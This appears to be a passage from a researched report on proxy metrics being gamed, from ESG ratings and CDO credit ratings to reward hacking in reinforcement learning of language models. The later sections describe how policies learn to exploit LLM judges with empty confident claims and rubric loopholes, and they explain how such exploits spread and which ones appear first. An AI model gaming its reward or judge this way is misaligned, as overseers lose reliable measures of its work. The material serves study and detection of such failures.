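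ESG ratings may go stale in a similar way. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that a team including Florian Berg and Jess Cornaggia found evidence that the world's largest ESG rater held ratings steady even when its own data called for a change. In its reply, *What a Recent Working Paper Gets Wrong About MSCI ESG Ratings*, MSCI disputes the claim that companies bunch near the thresholds between its letter grades. It says the current scores of about 9,000 issuers show no systematic bunching, and that it updated its methods to deal with earlier patterns. If a rater does hold grades steady, investors who can see the underlying data can tell which companies deserve a lower one.

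Some CDOs bought tranches of other CDOs, which gave sponsors another chance to choose which tranches to include. The AAA tranches that another CDO bought lost an average of 9.9 notches in two years, enough to take them from the top rating to junk, while those left out lost 4.3.

A downgrade is only the rater's later opinion, so it is weaker evidence than a missed payment. But the CDOs did lose money. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite an estimate by Cordell, Huang and Williams that $641 billion of CDOs would eventually lose $420 billion.

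### Did the buyers know?

The pure ratings-arbitrage explanation assumes that buyers understood the risk and wanted the high rating to satisfy their regulators. One common alternative is that investors worldwide wanted more AAA bonds than the supply of good collateral could support, so quality fell. Another is that well-informed sellers sold bad securities to buyers who didn't understand them.

Synthetic CDOs offer a test of the scarcity explanation. Their sponsors didn't have to buy securities, and several deals could name the same one, so a shortage of good collateral would not have constrained them. If scarcity was the problem, synthetic CDOs should have contained better securities than cash CDOs, but at a given rating they contained worse ones. With full controls, the difference shrinks to 0.3 notches and could be due to chance, but even equal quality would be hard to explain if scarcity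 were the main cause.

Synthetic CDOs also complicate the arbitrage explanation, because every deal has a party that gains when the named securities fail. If that party influences the choice of securities, it will want bad ones regardless of the capital rules. The SEC alleged that the hedge fund Paulson & Co. influenced the choice for one Goldman Sachs deal, Abacus 2007-AC1, while betting against the securities, and that Goldman did not adequately disclose this to the investors on the other side. Goldman paid $550 million to settle.

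Faltin-Traeger and Mayer doubt that buyers could have worked out the risk for themselves. The average CDO in their data held 119 securities, about six of which were tranches of other CDOs. Looking just one level into those other CDOs meant valuing nearly 800 securities, each backed by thousands of loans. Buyers couldn't rely on the number of ratings either, because the securities in CDOs had ratings from slightly more agencies than other securities did. Some sellers also seem not to have understood the risk, since Cordell and colleagues note that dealers ended up holding the most senior tranches themselves.

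Downgrades don't show what buyers knew. The data fit both arbitrage and ignorance, and different buyers may well have had different reasons. In either case, the sponsor profited from the rating's errors, and the rating misled the bank's regulator. It also misled the bank if the bank didn't know what it was buying.

### Raising an ESG score without improving

Companies have a motive to manage their ESG ratings. *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?* reports that ESG funds become more likely to pick a company after its rating rises for mechanical reasons unrelated to its conduct, though funds that already hold its shares don't buy more.

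Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, tested whether companies respond to the details of a rating formula. Their study, which still seems to be a working paper, uses monthly Sustainalytics ratings of 300 companies from August 2009 to September 2019. At the time, Sustainalytics scored a company from 0 to 100 on each of about 60 criteria in a typical month, such as whether it had a human rights policy or how much carbon it emitted for its size. The overall rating was a weighted sum of these scores, and Sustainalytics changed the weights from time to time. If companies manage their ratings, their scores on a criterion should rise when its weight does.

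A simple comparison could mislead, because scores drift upwards over time and some topics become fashionable with raters and companies at once. The regression therefore has three sets of fixed effects, which are separate constants that absorb such patterns:

$$\text{Score}_{i,c,t} = \beta\,\text{Weight}_{i,c,t} + \mu_{i,c} + \nu_{i,t} + \xi_{c,t} + \text{(weights in nearby months)} + \varepsilon_{i,c,t}$$

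Here $\mu_{i,c}$ controls for company $i$'s usual score on criterion $c$, $\nu_{i,t}$ for months $t$ in which the company did better across all criteria, and $\xi_{c,t}$ for months in which all companies did better on that criterion. The remaining variation shows whether a company scores unusually well on a criterion in the months when Sustainalytics gives that criterion unusually high weight for that company.

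The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.90, so an extra percentage point of weight goes with a rise of 0.9 points in the score. The rise comes in the same month as the change in weight. Scores don't fall when a weight is cut. The effect is clearest for environmental criteria and is not statistically significant for governance. It is positive in ten of the eleven calendar years, though significant in only five.

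The effect on a company's overall rating is small. When Sustainalytics raised a criterion's weight, the weight rose on average from 1.54% to 1.98%, and the average score on that criterion rose from 46.2 to 47.2. At a weight of 1.98%, one more point on a criterion adds only 0.02 points to the overall score. But criterion scores take only 17 values, most often 0 or 100, so the one-point average increase probably reflects a few large jumps. A company that goes from 0 to 100 on a criterion with that weight gains about two points overall.

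### Did the companies' conduct change?

The timing alone makes real improvement unlikely. Few companies can cut their emissions or staff turnover within a month, but a company can change what it discloses about them in an afternoon. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024) separates ESG disclosure, the information a company gives about its practices, from ESG performance, the actual effects of those practices.

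Cornaggia and Cornaggia used two outside sources to check companies' conduct. RepRisk, a news aggregator, counts incidents that harm a company's reputation, and the US Environmental Protection Agency records the toxic chemicals that companies release, recycle, treat or transfer. They first estimated the part of each criterion score that the weights predict. They then tested whether companies for which this part was higher had fewer incidents over the next year, or released smaller amounts of toxic chemicals over the next two years.

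The study found no link between predicted scores and incidents, even after weighting incidents by severity, novelty or reach, and almost no link with toxic chemicals. When the predicted score used only criteria meant to measure performance, companies with higher scores had less off-site treatment and transfer of chemicals two years later, but the difference was no more than 0.005 standard deviations for each standard deviation of score.

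These checks would miss many real improvements. The predicted part of a score is a straight-line function of the weight, so the test measures whether companies have fewer incidents when a criterion counts for more. Each weight applies to one criterion among dozens, but the incident counts cover a whole pillar (environmental, social or governance) and the chemical figures cover a whole company. A company could improve its record on renewable energy, for example, without changing either number. The chemical figures measure conduct directly, unlike incident counts, which depend on press coverage, but they can still mislead. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite a study by Duchin, Gao and Xu in which companies sold their polluting plants and looked greener, while pollution levels stayed the same.

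Another explanation is that Sustainalytics changed how it measured a criterion at the same time as it changed the weight. Scores do become more volatile when weights rise, as this predicts. Cornaggia and Cornaggia reply that new measurements should push scores down as well as up, but they saw only rises. Their reply isn't decisive, because a rater that gives a criterion more weight may also look harder for evidence, and a company that starts with a score of zero can only go up.

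Sustainalytics might also have chosen its weights to please the companies it rates. If so, it would tend to drop criteria on which companies' scores were poor or falling. But scores rose slightly before Sustainalytics dropped a criterion, and averaged 61.5 in the month it did so, compared with 47.6 for new criteria in their first month. This is evidence against a policy of dropping hard criteria, but it doesn't directly test how Sustainalytics set the weights of the criteria it kept.

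Cornaggia and Cornaggia favour the explanation that companies persuade the rater to raise their scores. Before publishing a rating, Sustainalytics sends a draft to the company and asks for comments and further information. Its head of ESG research has said that people inside companies "forcefully argue for their point of view." The rise in scores is largest for criteria that measure preparedness, which a company can often meet by writing a policy. It also tends to be larger for companies with more European customers or more shares held by ESG funds, although the pattern among funds is uneven.

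Nobody in the study observed these conversations, so the evidence for lobbying is circumstantial and much weaker than the evidence that scores rose with the weights. A rating can also rise without any effort from the company. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that companies that share major shareholders with a rating agency tend to get higher ESG ratings from it. When a change in the agency's ownership created such a link, the company's rating then rose. Cornaggia and Cornaggia also cite a Bloomberg Businessweek review of 155 upgrades by MSCI, which concluded that up to half of the companies had done nothing except benefit from changes in method.

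### Portfolio policies trained on ESG scores

A trading policy with ESG scores in its reward favours a company that raised its score through what it says about itself as much as one that earned the same score through its conduct. Researchers would have to measure what the companies in the portfolio actually did to know how much harm this does, and recent studies of learned ESG portfolios mostly don't.

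In *Eliciting ESG Preferences for Reinforcement Learning-Based Portfolio Optimization*, Dispoto, Restelli and Ventre (2026) trained a policy to trade ten large US stocks. Its reward combines the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, with how far the portfolio's ESG scores beat those of an equally weighted portfolio. Real rating histories are expensive, so the researchers invented three agencies that put different weights on environmental, social and governance performance. When the user makes one agency count for more, the policy shifts its holdings sharply towards the companies that agency rates highly.

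In one test, a language model played a European portfolio manager and chose between pairs of portfolios. The weights fitted to its choices were 0.86 for the score from the second of three agencies, 0.13 for the Sharpe ratio and almost nothing for the other two agencies' scores. On later market data, the portfolio scored higher than a policy that pursued only the Sharpe ratio, by 17% with the first agency, 32% with the second and 58% with the third, which had no weight.

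The three agencies' scores could easily rise together here because they are all based on the same invented sector profiles. With real agencies, a gain like that might look like independent confirmation that the portfolio had improved. The profiles represent the sectors' underlying performance, so Dispoto and colleagues could have graded the portfolios against them, but they report only the agencies' scores, which show that the policy follows the scores it is given. The effect on risk-adjusted returns is also unclear, as the Sharpe ratio fell by 0.023 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.151.

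Li, Ke and Cao (2026), in *Beyond ESG Scores*, trained policies to trade shares in thirty large US companies for profit while keeping ESG costs within a budget. In one version, the costs came from ordinary static ESG scores. As a simple control that more studies could copy, another version used the same scores shuffled among the companies, so that an oil company might get a software company's score. If the scores carry information that the policy uses, shuffling should change its trades.

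Shuffling the scores made no visible difference. Over five training runs for each set-up, the gap between real and shuffled scores was 0.00 for return, turnover and both measures of return relative to risk. The authors conclude that static scores are nearly indistinguishable from noise as a source of constraints.

The exact zeros suggest a simpler explanation. Policies trained on two different sets of costs would normally differ at least a little, but if neither set ever pushed the policy over its budget, both versions would have learned to trade in the same way. The constraint would then have been too loose for the scores to have any effect, whether or not they contained useful information. One measure, the largest ratio of ESG cost to budget, did differ by an average of 0.27. Identical trades could produce that gap if the researchers calculated each version's ESG costs from its own scores.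 The figure is also an absolute difference, so it doesn't show which version did better.

Li and colleagues propose replacing static scores with a model that estimates the ESG cost of each proposed trade from news and official records. This should catch a new scandal sooner than a yearly rating would. But they train the model on labels from a formula they wrote, then freeze it before training the trading policy, so the policy is still trained against a fixed scorer. The main results also use this model to measure ESG violations, so if the policy had found a flaw in the model, the violations would have looked low. Even by this measure, every method they tested on the US stocks exceeded its ESG budget by at least 74% at some point in the test year.

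Historical scores can also be misleading. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite work by Berg, Fabisik and Sautner showing that the data provider Refinitiv sometimes rewrites its past ESG scores, and that the rewritten scores appear to be positively linked to stock returns. A policy trained on the revised scores could learn to profit by buying stocks with high scores, using a pattern investors could not have seen at the time.

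Investors may not need to target ESG scores to get a portfolio that scores well. In *We studied 235 stocks*, a Fortune commentary, Makridis and Simaan (2023) reported that trading rules based only on returns ended up with higher ESG scores than rules that used ESG data. They blamed noise in the ESG metrics and called the allocation that results from targeting them "economically and environmentally worse" than the market's. Noise alone doesn't easily explain this reversal, because in the best-of-100 example it made selection less effective but didn't make the selected output worse than average.

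The commentary is very probably based on Makridis and Simaan's *Balancing Returns and Responsibility* (2023), which they posted two days earlier and last revised in May 2026. According to the current abstract, which is milder, investors can reach a comparable ESG standing with return-based rules alone, and ESG-based rules don't consistently give better returns for their risk. In both versions, the ESG outcome is the portfolio's later score. An investor can use that to judge whether targeting the score raises it, but not to support a claim about the environment.

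Scientific Beta's *Green Dilution* (2023) found that ESG ratings have little or no relation to carbon intensity, meaning a company's carbon emissions relative to its size, even when the comparison uses only the environmental part of the rating. Scientific Beta sells stock indices, so it has a commercial interest in how investors build green portfolios. It advises investors to use ESG criteria only to exclude companies, and then to weight the remaining stocks to minimise carbon intensity itself.

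## How reinforcement learning finds a frozen scorer's mistakes

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can exploit its scorer's mistakes without any information about the scorer, unlike a company that studies its rater's formula before deciding what to disclose. If the policy happens to write a bad answer that the scorer overrates, the training algorithm makes that kind of answer more common.

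### One mistake, step by step

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. An LLM judge compared each answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it, and this verdict was the only reward. Some judges accept text that contains no solution, such as a confident claim to be right. In one run, such claims made up about 2% of the model's answers at the start. (The researchers had fine-tuned the model to produce them, because it almost never does so otherwise.)

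At each training step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. At first, five or six of these 256 answers were empty claims, and the judge accepted about three of them. GRPO made the accepted answers more probable, so the model wrote more empty claims in later steps and earned more rewards for them. By step 60, the share of test answers that were empty claims the judge wrongly accepted had risen by at least five percentage points.

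The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so honest attempts become rarer as the exploit becomes more common. This can also remove the training signal that would reverse the process. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that a group of answers has no effect on a GRPO update if they all get the same reward. If all eight answers to a problem are empty claims and the judge accepts every one, that group doesn't push the model back towards solving the problem.

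### Why exploits gain more on hard problems

GRPO scores each answer relative to its group. For an answer with reward $r_i$ the result, called the advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, the advantage depends only on how many of the eight answers the judge accepts. The table uses a standard deviation that divides by seven instead of eight, as Lyu and colleagues' formula does.

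| Accepted answers out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

On a hard problem, an accepted exploit may be the only success in its group and get an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.35 on an easy problem where six honest answers also succeed.

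Failed exploits also affect training, and they receive a larger penalty on easy problems. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability $f$ and accepts a share $q$ of all answers, the pattern's average advantage is roughly $(f-q)/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. A pattern that they accept 61% of the time therefore has an average advantage of about +1.0 on hard problems, where it spreads quickly, and −0.06 on easy ones, where it slowly fades.

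The experiments support this. The hard set contained problems that the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy set contained problems it solved five to seven times. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the problem set. The model exploited the judge only on the hard set in seven pairs, and only on the easy set in none. Difficulty may not be the only reason, because the problems in the two sets also came from different sources.

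Some developers drop the division by the standard deviation. Lambert points out that this gives less weight to problems the model rarely solves, which may carry a valuable signal. Dropping the division also does little against exploits. By Lyu and colleagues' figures, an accepted exploit's advantage on hard problems would fall from about 2.6 times its advantage on easy ones to about 2.2 times.

### Predicting the first exploit

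Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define an exploit's exposure as its propensity (the share of the starting policy's answers that contain it) multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate on it. Multiplying exposure by 256 gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step, which was 3.3 in the run with the empty claims.

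They tested 14 patterns known from earlier studies of judges. To measure false-positive rates, they submitted each pattern as the answer to 471 problems. To measure propensity, they sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy, about 5% as many as a training run uses.

The unmodified model wrote these patterns in 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the patterns. They made three versions of the model, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This let them vary how often the model wrote a pattern independently of how readily a judge accepted it.

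The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, both problem sets and the three versions of the model. Nine more tested three further judges on hard problems, and three used a model without planted patterns. The model exploited its judge in 12 runs, all with planted patterns and hard problems. The table compares exposure with simpler predictors. Its last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher on the predictor than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

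| Predictor | Runs in which it named the first exploit | Chance of ranking an exploited pattern higher (24 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Low accuracy of the judge | cannot name a pattern | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit was neither the pattern the model wrote most often nor the one the judge accepted most readily. In the main runs, the model never exploited a pattern expected to earn fewer than 1.92 rewards per step. The first exploits had earned between 234 and 804 rewards when the model began using them much more often, which explains why a pattern expected to earn twice as many rewards per step reached that point in about half as many steps.

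These 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three versions of the model. False-positive rate alone is also good at distinguishing dangerous patterns from harmless ones. Including exposure improves on it most when a judge readily accepts a pattern that the policy rarely writes.

### Advance predictions and later takeovers

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten more runs. In four of these, they repeated an earlier run but rejected one pattern by rule, as a developer might to patch a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of these four runs, while false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the run where exposure's prediction was wrong, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of all answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage over an honest attempt.

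Patching delayed exploitation only briefly. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the model had originally exploited, the first exploit came 10 steps later than before in one and 20 in the other.

The other six runs used models with just two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. One pattern was more common, and the judge accepted the other more readily. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. The exploits also began to spread rapidly within the predicted ranges, but these were wide (steps 44 to 153 in one case), and the exploits always came earlier than the central prediction. The researchers trained only models for which exposure clearly favoured one pattern, and they replaced one pair of patterns because the prediction was too uncertain. These runs therefore don't show how well exposure predicts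 the first exploit when the two patterns have similar exposure.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In one of these runs, the judge accepted one pattern on 61% of problems and another on 90%. The first began to spread at step 50 because the model wrote it more than five times as often as the second. As it filled the groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards 61% and its advantage shrank towards zero. The second pattern still had a large advantage. It began to spread at step 70 and had replaced the first by the end of training. In all six runs with a later exploit, the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate.

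The main limit of this study is that the researchers planted the exploits. It shows that propensity matters, but not how an exploit first appears in an ordinary model. It also covers only one small policy, trained without a KL penalty on one kind of problem. A larger policy may find patterns that nobody has listed, and an audit can't calculate exposure for those.

### Why an accurate judge can be a bad reward

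Policies can also find exploits that nobody planted. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker graded each answer, and an LLM judge re-graded those it rejected. Fine-tuning the judge improved its precision on such answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 training iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply, while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy did not rise with it and later fell steeply.

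The run with the original judge did not have this problem. At its best, that policy averaged 57.3% on mathematics tests, compared with 55.6% for the policy trained with the improved judge and 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone.

Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges and found the same order. The improved judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted two of the planted patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the improved judge in all three runs and the original in one.

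*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO as natural selection among types of answer. In the model, the outcome depends on a quantity that accuracy doesn't capture, $J$, which is the rate at which a judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out and the judge's errors only slow learning. If $J$ is below zero, wrong answers take over.

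Lyu and colleagues measured the accuracy of six judges on ordinary answers, and their figures imply a $J$ of about 0.87 to 0.98. The policy still exploited several of these judges, using patterns that ordinary answers almost never contain. An average acceptance rate also hides differences between problems. In the run with the empty claims, the judge always gives the same text the same verdict on a given problem, so a 61% acceptance rate means the claim works every time on 61% of problems. The original model solved problems in the hard set only about one time in six.

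Noise seems less dangerous when no answer can reliably trigger it. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment where models trained on fixed tasks kept most of their gains with up to 15% noise in the verdicts. In its own experiments, where a model also invented its training tasks, training collapsed at higher noise levels even though $J$ was still positive.

The type of judge mattered more than its size. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge with 35 billion parameters accepted one pattern on 85% of problems. xVerify-0.5B, a small judge that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a larger version of xVerify and saw no sign of exploitation.

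### Exploits that ride along with honest answers

Under a pass-or-fail judge, exploits compete with honest answers, but when the score has several parts, one answer can both do the task and exploit the scorer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a judge that added 0.5 to the normal rubric score of any answer with a chosen irrelevant feature. They tested eight combinations of feature and task.

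The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of them, starting between step 68 and step 478. The total score then kept climbing while the normal score fell or stalled. In the worst case on health questions, the policy scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

The exploit started earlier when the feature tended to occur in good answers. The researchers divided the odds of finding the feature in successful answers by the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones, using answers from the first 60 steps. Exploitation began within 116 steps when this ratio was above 0.9, but took more than 450 steps to begin when it was below 0.6. Rewarding the good answers probably also made the feature more common, in effect raising its propensity. However, six cases are too few to establish a rule, and the normal score came from an LLM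 judge with its own flaws.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Researchers measured the overall effect of such exploits before they could trace individual ones. The classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. The researchers used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. They could then track the larger model's score throughout optimisation, which would have been very expensive with human raters.

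The smaller model's score kept rising, while the reference score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the reference score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly it turns into a loss. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

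Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its reference score peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the peak and to fall from it, so the same KL limit allows different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

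Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). Dropping the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem.

True reward doesn't always rise and then fall. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero throughout. Wahi notes that, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true quality under selection can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Someone who waits for a peak before stopping may therefore never see one.

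The 2022 study also left open how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit for a simplified case in which the qualities of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the trainer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality can't exceed

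$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The data term appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about any others. Picking the best of these gives a gain that grows as slowly as the best-of-100 example did, so doubling the limit takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons.

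In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the reference, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. The highest reference score grew roughly as the theory predicts, although for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm of $M$ fitted almost as well. A trainer with a fixed set of ratings can't increase $M$, so any KL beyond that ceiling adds risk without raising the achievable quality. The formula levels off instead of falling, so it doesn't explain why quality declines. The experiments only selected or reweighted sampled answers, so they don't show whether the same law holds when training changes the policy's weights.

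### Changing weights, selecting outputs and rewriting prompts

Wahi compares these three ways of optimising the same score in a small example with five possible answers. At the start, the model gives a worthless answer half the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a good one 16% of the time. The other two answers are rare and poor. One scorer overrates the two rare answers, and another overrates the common worthless one.

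The exact optimum under a KL penalty stands in for weight training, and best-of-n with up to 4,096 candidates stands in for selection. Prompt rewriting can shift the probabilities in only one fixed direction, and only up to a limit. The table gives the true average quality, including a few values calculated from Wahi's definitions.

| Method | Rare answers overrated: best quality | Rare answers overrated: quality at the strongest setting | Common answer overrated: quality at the strongest setting |
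|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompts | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Prompt rewriting looks safe against the first scorer because its limit keeps it from concentrating on the rare answers. The limit gives little protection against the second scorer, because that scorer's flaw involves an answer the model already gives often. Quality falls to 0.04, lower than with weight training. Wahi concludes that none of the three methods is always the safest. The example can't show how large the losses would be in practice, since the strongest settings are arbitrary and real prompts don't work so simply.

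A pass-or-fail judge limits how far best-of-n can exploit it, because best-of-n has to choose at random among the accepted answers. The empty claims, for example, made up 2.1% of answers and passed 61% of the time. If the judge accepted 21% of all answers, best-of-n would return an empty claim only about 6% of the time, however many candidates it drew. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because each update changes what the policy writes next. With a finely graded score, the limit on best-of-n also disappears, since an exploit can outscore every honest answer.

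Wahi also describes a production system in which a new prompt raised the share of explanations that passed an LLM judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. People can read a prompt and restore an earlier version, whereas an exploit stored in a model's weights is much harder to see. But a short, harmless-looking instruction can still change behaviour a great deal, so the answers it produces still need testing.

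Many systems combine the three methods, and their effects can build on each other. A prompt may make an exploit more common, best-of-n may select it, and a developer may then train the next model on the selected answers. That model is more likely to use the exploit from the start, even before any reinforcement learning.

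## Which mistakes get exploited in text, image, translation and molecule scorers

Researchers planted many of the exploits described so far. Studying these helps show how an exploit spreads, but not which mistakes policies exploit in the scorers people use. Identifying those mistakes requires evidence from outside the scorer, such as human ratings or known correct answers, and this evidence is much better for some scorers than for others.

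### Judges that check only part of a criterion

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. An LLM judge checked each answer against a rubric specific to the question, and the reward was the weighted share of the criteria that the judge marked as met. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which was not used in training, graded the answers against the same rubrics.

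Before training, the weak judge gave the model's answers credit that the panel's majority vote denied on about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria. The strong judge did so on about 5% of criteria in each field.

To measure exploitation, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and picked out the criteria that the training judge credited at the later one but not at the earlier one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

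$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies did no better in medicine with the weak judge, where the rate for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also rose about 25 points from near 39%.

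These rates don't mean that most of the policy's reward was false. A judge is more likely to be wrong about a criterion when its verdict has just changed from no to yes than when it credits the criterion every time, so a noisy judge would have a high rate even if the policy had learned nothing. The rise in the rate is more informative. It can come from more false credits or fewer genuine ones, and both are bad for the trainer. The panel's score for the policy levelled off while the weak judge's score kept climbing. The rate also leaves out any mistake that even one panel member shares, so in that respect it is too low.

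HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gives a separate check. The weak-judge policy's score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of what it had gained. The strong-judge policy was still improving at the end. (The policy's own output probabilities gave a similar warning, through a measure that the researchers call the self-internalisation gap.)

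The researchers then asked GPT-5.4 to describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 false credits and grouped the descriptions into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion | 36% | Advises stopping the drug and calling a doctor | Advises only stopping the drug |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 35% | Explains why the drug is unsafe in pregnancy | Calls it unsafe but gives no reason |
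| Accepts a loose match | 29% | Names low potassium as a side effect | Mentions changes in blood salts |

Better instructions would probably not have prevented the most common mistake, because the prompt already told the judge, with one exception, to reject any criterion that the answer did not fully meet.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect general weaknesses in checking answers against rubrics, not quirks of one model. That is plausible, although a single model described all the cases, and the count includes only mistakes that the panel caught. The study also had only one training run for each combination of field and judge.

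### Qualities that the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly would miss whatever the rubric doesn't mention. To separate this problem from judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

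The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so poor judging can't easily explain the reversal. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight goes to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% goes to checking that statements are true or that something unwanted is absent. Training raised the share of criteria of the first kind that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the second slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. With those weights, the policy gained roughly 13 points out of 100 on the first kind and lost about 0.2 on the second. Such a reward favours adding doubtful claims, and the answers did become longer, with more claims and more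 false ones. This evidence is correlational, because the study did not test whether training on rebalanced rubrics removes the problem.

Judges without a rubric have biases of their own, but a length bias would more likely have hidden the decline than caused it, because reward models and LLM judges are better known for overrating long answers than for underrating them.

The strong-judge policy's HealthBench score rose until the end of training, so it didn't reveal the problem. Like the reward, HealthBench is a set of rubrics, with 76% of its weight on things an answer should contain. An outside test can miss the same flaws as a reward even if different people wrote it.

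A stronger judge still reduced the loss in overall quality, measured without the rubric. In medicine, quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one, and in science by 0.31 and 1.65 respectively. (The 0.95 differs from the 1.02 above because it comes from a separate comparison.) But even the best of the four policies, the science policy trained with the strong judge, won only 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons with the model it started from.

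### Criteria that reward a false claim

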